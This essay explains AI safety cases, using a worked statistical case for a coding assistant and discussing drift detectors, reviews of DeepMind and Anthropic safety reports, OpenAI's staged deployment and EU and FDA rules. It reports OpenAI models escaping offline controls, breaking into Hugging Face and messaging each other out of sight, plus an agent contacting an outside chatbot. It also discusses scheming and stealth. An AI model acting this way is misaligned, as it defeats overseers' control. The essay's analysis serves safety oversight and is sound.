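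Gaps in detection also occur at companies that monitor heavily. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company had deployed classifiers in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for about eleven months the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats. A low count of blocked requests from contractors in that period would therefore not have been evidence that their requests were safe.

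### Write access for everyone, argued twice

The coding company wants to give everyone write access and expects newcomers to run 70% of sessions. Its first draft of a safety case might look like this.

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Claim | If everyone gets write access, fewer than 0.5% of sessions will cause harm |
| Context | Normal use |
| Evidence | 20 harms in 10,000 logged write sessions, or 0.2% |
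| Argument | Write sessions have been safe, so new write sessions will be safe |
| Assumptions | None stated |

If sessions are independent, 20 harms in 10,000 give a 95% upper bound of 0.29%, well below the limit. But the log includes no newcomers with write access, and this defeater removes the support for 70% of the sessions the claim covers. A longer log would lower the upper bound but would not remove the defeater.

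To repair the case, the company narrows the claim and collects evidence about the people it concerns.

| Part | Repaired version |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next three months, fewer than 0.5% of newcomers' write sessions will cause harm |
| Context | The current model, with approval prompts on and no access to live databases |
| Evidence | Stage 1: 4,000 newcomers, chosen at random, get write access to copies of their files. Auditors check one random session from each and find at most 12 harms. Stage 2: the same with 4,000 other newcomers, on real files with backups |
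| Argument | The trial measures the harm rate among newcomers directly, so the company need not borrow the rate of experienced users |
| Assumptions | Later newcomers resemble those in the trial. Newcomers do not hand over much riskier work as they get used to the access. Auditors find nearly all harms |
| Withdrawal | Pause write access for newcomers after a 13th harm in either stage, any permanent loss of data, or a new model version. After launch, keep auditing random sessions under a stopping rule |

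The limit is 12 harms because, if the true rate were 0.5%, 4,000 independent sessions would produce 20 harms on average, and 12 or fewer only 3.9% of the time. If the true rate is 0.2%, the average is 8 and the assistant passes a stage 94% of the time. Passing a stage therefore scores about 0.92 on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure when the choice is between these two rates. However, an assistant with a rate of 0.2% still fails at least one of the two stages about 12% of the time. These figures hold only if sessions are independent, so the company would need more newcomers if several came from the same team.

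Stage 1 protects users' files by using copies, but people might check edits to a copy less carefully than edits to their own work, so the results may not reflect how they normally behave. Stage 2 tests this by measuring the harm rate on real files. If that rate is much higher or lower than the rate on copies, copies are a poor substitute and the company should not rely on them in its next trial.

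The repaired claim covers newcomers only. To get back to a claim about everyone, the company can combine the upper bound for newcomers from one stage, 0.49%, with the 0.29% for experienced users:

0.3 × 0.29% + 0.7 × 0.49% = 0.43%.

This is below the limit, but it also relies on the earlier assumption that experienced users' access did not depend on how risky their tasks were. The company could avoid that assumption by including experienced users in the trial.

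Bloomfield and Rushby note that the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the statements that support it. Each of the two upper bounds carries a 5% risk of error. If the company also has 3% doubt about each of its four assumptions, the total could reach 22%, leaving 78% confidence in the claim even though its statistics were all at the 95% level. If the doubts are independent, multiplying the confidence figures gives 80%. Such numbers deserve caution. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments, all of which could give implausible results, and they generally prefer rough grades such as "high" and "medium". The sum is still useful as a warning that a case with many assumptions may not be very safe, even if each assumption is fairly safe.

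### What drift detectors can notice

After launch, the company might install a drift detector, which compares recent inputs with those in the log and raises an alarm when their distribution has changed. An out-of-distribution detector examines inputs one at a time and flags those unlike anything in the log. Both help to check coverage. If newcomers ask the assistant to configure hospital equipment for the first time in the system's use, either detector could flag the requests, and the assistant could fall back to read-only access until a person has looked at them.

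The harm rate depends on the inputs and on what happens with each kind of input:

harm rate = Σ_x P(x) × P(harm | x).

These detectors only watch P(x). The next table shows two invented changes that double the harm rate from 0.2% to 0.4%.

| | Share of sessions with database changes | Harm rate, database changes | Harm rate, other edits | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
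| Users request more database changes | 30% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| A database command stops asking before it overwrites data | 10% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A good detector would detect a tripling in the share of database changes. It would miss the change to the database command, because users make the same requests as before and only the results differ. In a selection diagram, the S then points to harm, not to the requests. The same goes for a new model version, which can respond differently to unchanged requests.

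The company can catch such a change only by measuring outcomes. In 1,000 audited sessions with database changes, it would expect 11 harms before the command changed and 31 afterwards, which is a clear difference. In 100 audited sessions, it would expect about one harm before and three after, which could easily be chance. Audits should therefore concentrate on the kinds of sessions where harm is most likely, and the company should correct for this oversampling when it estimates the overall rate.

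Detectors cannot detect changes in anything they do not receive as input. A newcomer and an expert may both type "fix the failing test", and a detector that reads only the text will flag neither request as unfamiliar. Unless the detector also receives the user's experience as an input, the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the log covers newcomers. A detector may also raise an alarm when users switch to a new programming language that the assistant handles well. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the harm rate, but it shouldn't by itself count as a rebutting defeater.

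### How developers use deployment experience

Lee and colleagues list operational and field data among seven families of evidence for AI safety cases. They also note that when a company builds a product on somebody else's model, the vendor may change the model without notice. The company's safety case, which describes a particular configuration, then relies on evidence about a system the company no longer runs.

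Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. In their view, developers often conclude that a system is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step in the safety argument. The same criticism applies to clean deployment logs, which show that no problems were observed but not why.

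In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and four colleagues reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind researchers had published for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They applied Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Bloomfield, had helped to create. The Google DeepMind researchers had argued that a misaligned AI, one that covertly pursues its own goals, could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert. They used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these.

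Most of the evidence came from tests built for the purpose, but one step applied the past record of human workers to AI systems. The researchers reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues replied with two counterexamples that required no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers also doubted that the same mechanisms apply to AI systems, which work faster and at larger scale than employees and whose errors are more likely to coincide.

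Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment. They could not tell where the second claim was meant to apply, because Google DeepMind's researchers had written "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, with which tools, or whether the term covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also wanted to know how long the case stays valid and what observed behavior would invalidate it, particularly since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on.

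Barrett and colleagues' criticism is severe partly because they judged the document as if it supported a decision to deploy, although they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it that way or had meant it as research. They praised it as unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and its clear structure made many of their objections possible.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, relies more directly on deployment experience, putting experience with prior models first among its reasons for expecting little risk. Anthropic argued that it had deployed earlier models so widely that signs of coherent misaligned goals would probably have surfaced, and that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor in training and capabilities that a dramatic difference in alignment was unlikely. In the terms of the table above, this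 assumes that monitoring would detect such goals and that the mechanism behind them is the same in both models. It also requires coverage, because a model that misbehaves only when the stakes are very high could have a clean record across millions of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, also has a section on experience with prior models, alongside one on training incentives that could support the claim without relying on past deployments.

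Anthropic has sometimes stated the limits of such an argument. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) extended its conclusions to Claude Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. In a later risk update, Anthropic (2026) again listed usage patterns and experience with prior models as background evidence. Three days after publication, it narrowed some of the update's statements. It clarified that certain passages covered only alignment failures similar to those it had already found in Claude Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

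METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. The August report covered models up to July 15, 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold works as a withdrawal trigger, so reviewers who disagree about whether a model has crossed it also disagree about whether the old argument still applies.

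Reviewers also need access to data to check assumptions about monitoring. For its review of automated research in the August report, METR received a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto that review's publication, though it made no redactions. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in its reasoning but cannot test whether the monitors would have caught what the company says they would.

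In September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. That amounts to doubting that the mechanisms stay the same when capability increases, which is when a developer would most like to reuse an old monitoring record.

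OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review between stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes it in detail. Before employees may use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI replays recorded tasks from its coding agent to see how the new model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts its monitors raised while employees used the model and looks for changes in the model's behavior.

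OpenAI uses each stage as evidence for the next but acknowledges that conditions change between them. When employees use the model, it gains access to the internet, internal messages and source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. Public release brings many more kinds of tasks and users, including people who try to make the model cause harm. OpenAI therefore runs more tests before release and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise treats monitoring, deployment simulation and adversarial auditing as separate methods and explains where each falls short.

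OpenAI's record shows why a safety case should not rely entirely on one safeguard that has held so far. In July 2026, its models got past controls meant to keep them offline during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They had used an internal software package service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. A withdrawal trigger needs to work about that fast if the system can do damage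 quickly.

### What rules ask when a system changes

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life. This post-market monitoring should show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. A provider must also have the system assessed again after a substantial modification, meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

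These duties complement each other, but a substantial modification is defined as a change to the system or its purpose. If a company leaves its software alone and its users grow careless, that definition does not trigger a new assessment, even though last year's harm rate may no longer hold. Only monitoring would reveal the problem, and only if the company measures outcomes. A coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

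Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a separate code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a signatory can skip independent outside evaluation of a new model for a given risk if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a model whose risk the signatory has already judged acceptable. For the new model to count, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and must know of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, available tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.

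This is a legal version of the same-mechanisms assumption, stricter than pointing to a clean log. Its weak point is the word "know", because two models can have equal benchmark scores and no known differences, yet behave differently in situations absent from both the tests and the log. The code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their justification, and to update their reports when new tools, further training or new uses undermine it.

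The rules cover internal use less fully. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under EU and Californian law, applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible for the July break-in.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers ask for advance approval of planned changes. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, sets out the test methods and acceptance criteria for each one, and assesses its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still need a new review. For example, the maker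 of a model used in hospitals could get permission to retrain it on each hospital's records if its accuracy on new patients stays above a set level.

Such a plan closely resembles the coding company's repaired case, because the company has to choose the test and the pass mark before it sees the results. The plan works best for changes that someone can describe beforehand. A vendor that replaces a general-purpose model every few weeks often cannot say in advance what the next version will do differently, so it would have to base the plan on outcomes, such as the harm rate in a trial, rather than the details of the update.

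### Whether stated assumptions become paperwork

A company can write down all six assumptions, mark each as "reviewed" and launch anyway. Safety engineers call this paper safety, and Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could lead to it. They also discuss criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for support, and a neat diagram can make a weak argument look complete.

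Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly. In established practice, engineers begin the case when they begin the design, use it to decide which evidence to collect, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. To guard against one-sidedness, Bloomfield and Rushby add a countercase, in which a different team tries to prove that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues wrote three countercases in their review and found them a useful source of new objections. But they concede that a safety case builds understanding only in a culture that supports this, which no format can guarantee.

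Time is a harder problem, because that one review took about four person-months and a developer might release several models while the reviewers work. Writing the assumptions down can save effort, because a change seldom affects all of them. A new model version requires new evidence on mechanisms and detection, but may not affect the analysis of who uses the product. A new group of customers mainly raises questions about coverage and feedback. A company that never wrote its assumptions down must review everything or nothing, and under commercial pressure it will probably skip the review.

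A safety case that never changes a decision is just paperwork. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself time to reach its safety standards. The coding company's safety case would be tested when auditors find a 13th harm during a popular launch. The company can make the pause more likely by giving the authority to order it to someone who does not answer to the product team, and by publishing the limit in advance, so that customers would notice if the company quietly raised it to 20.
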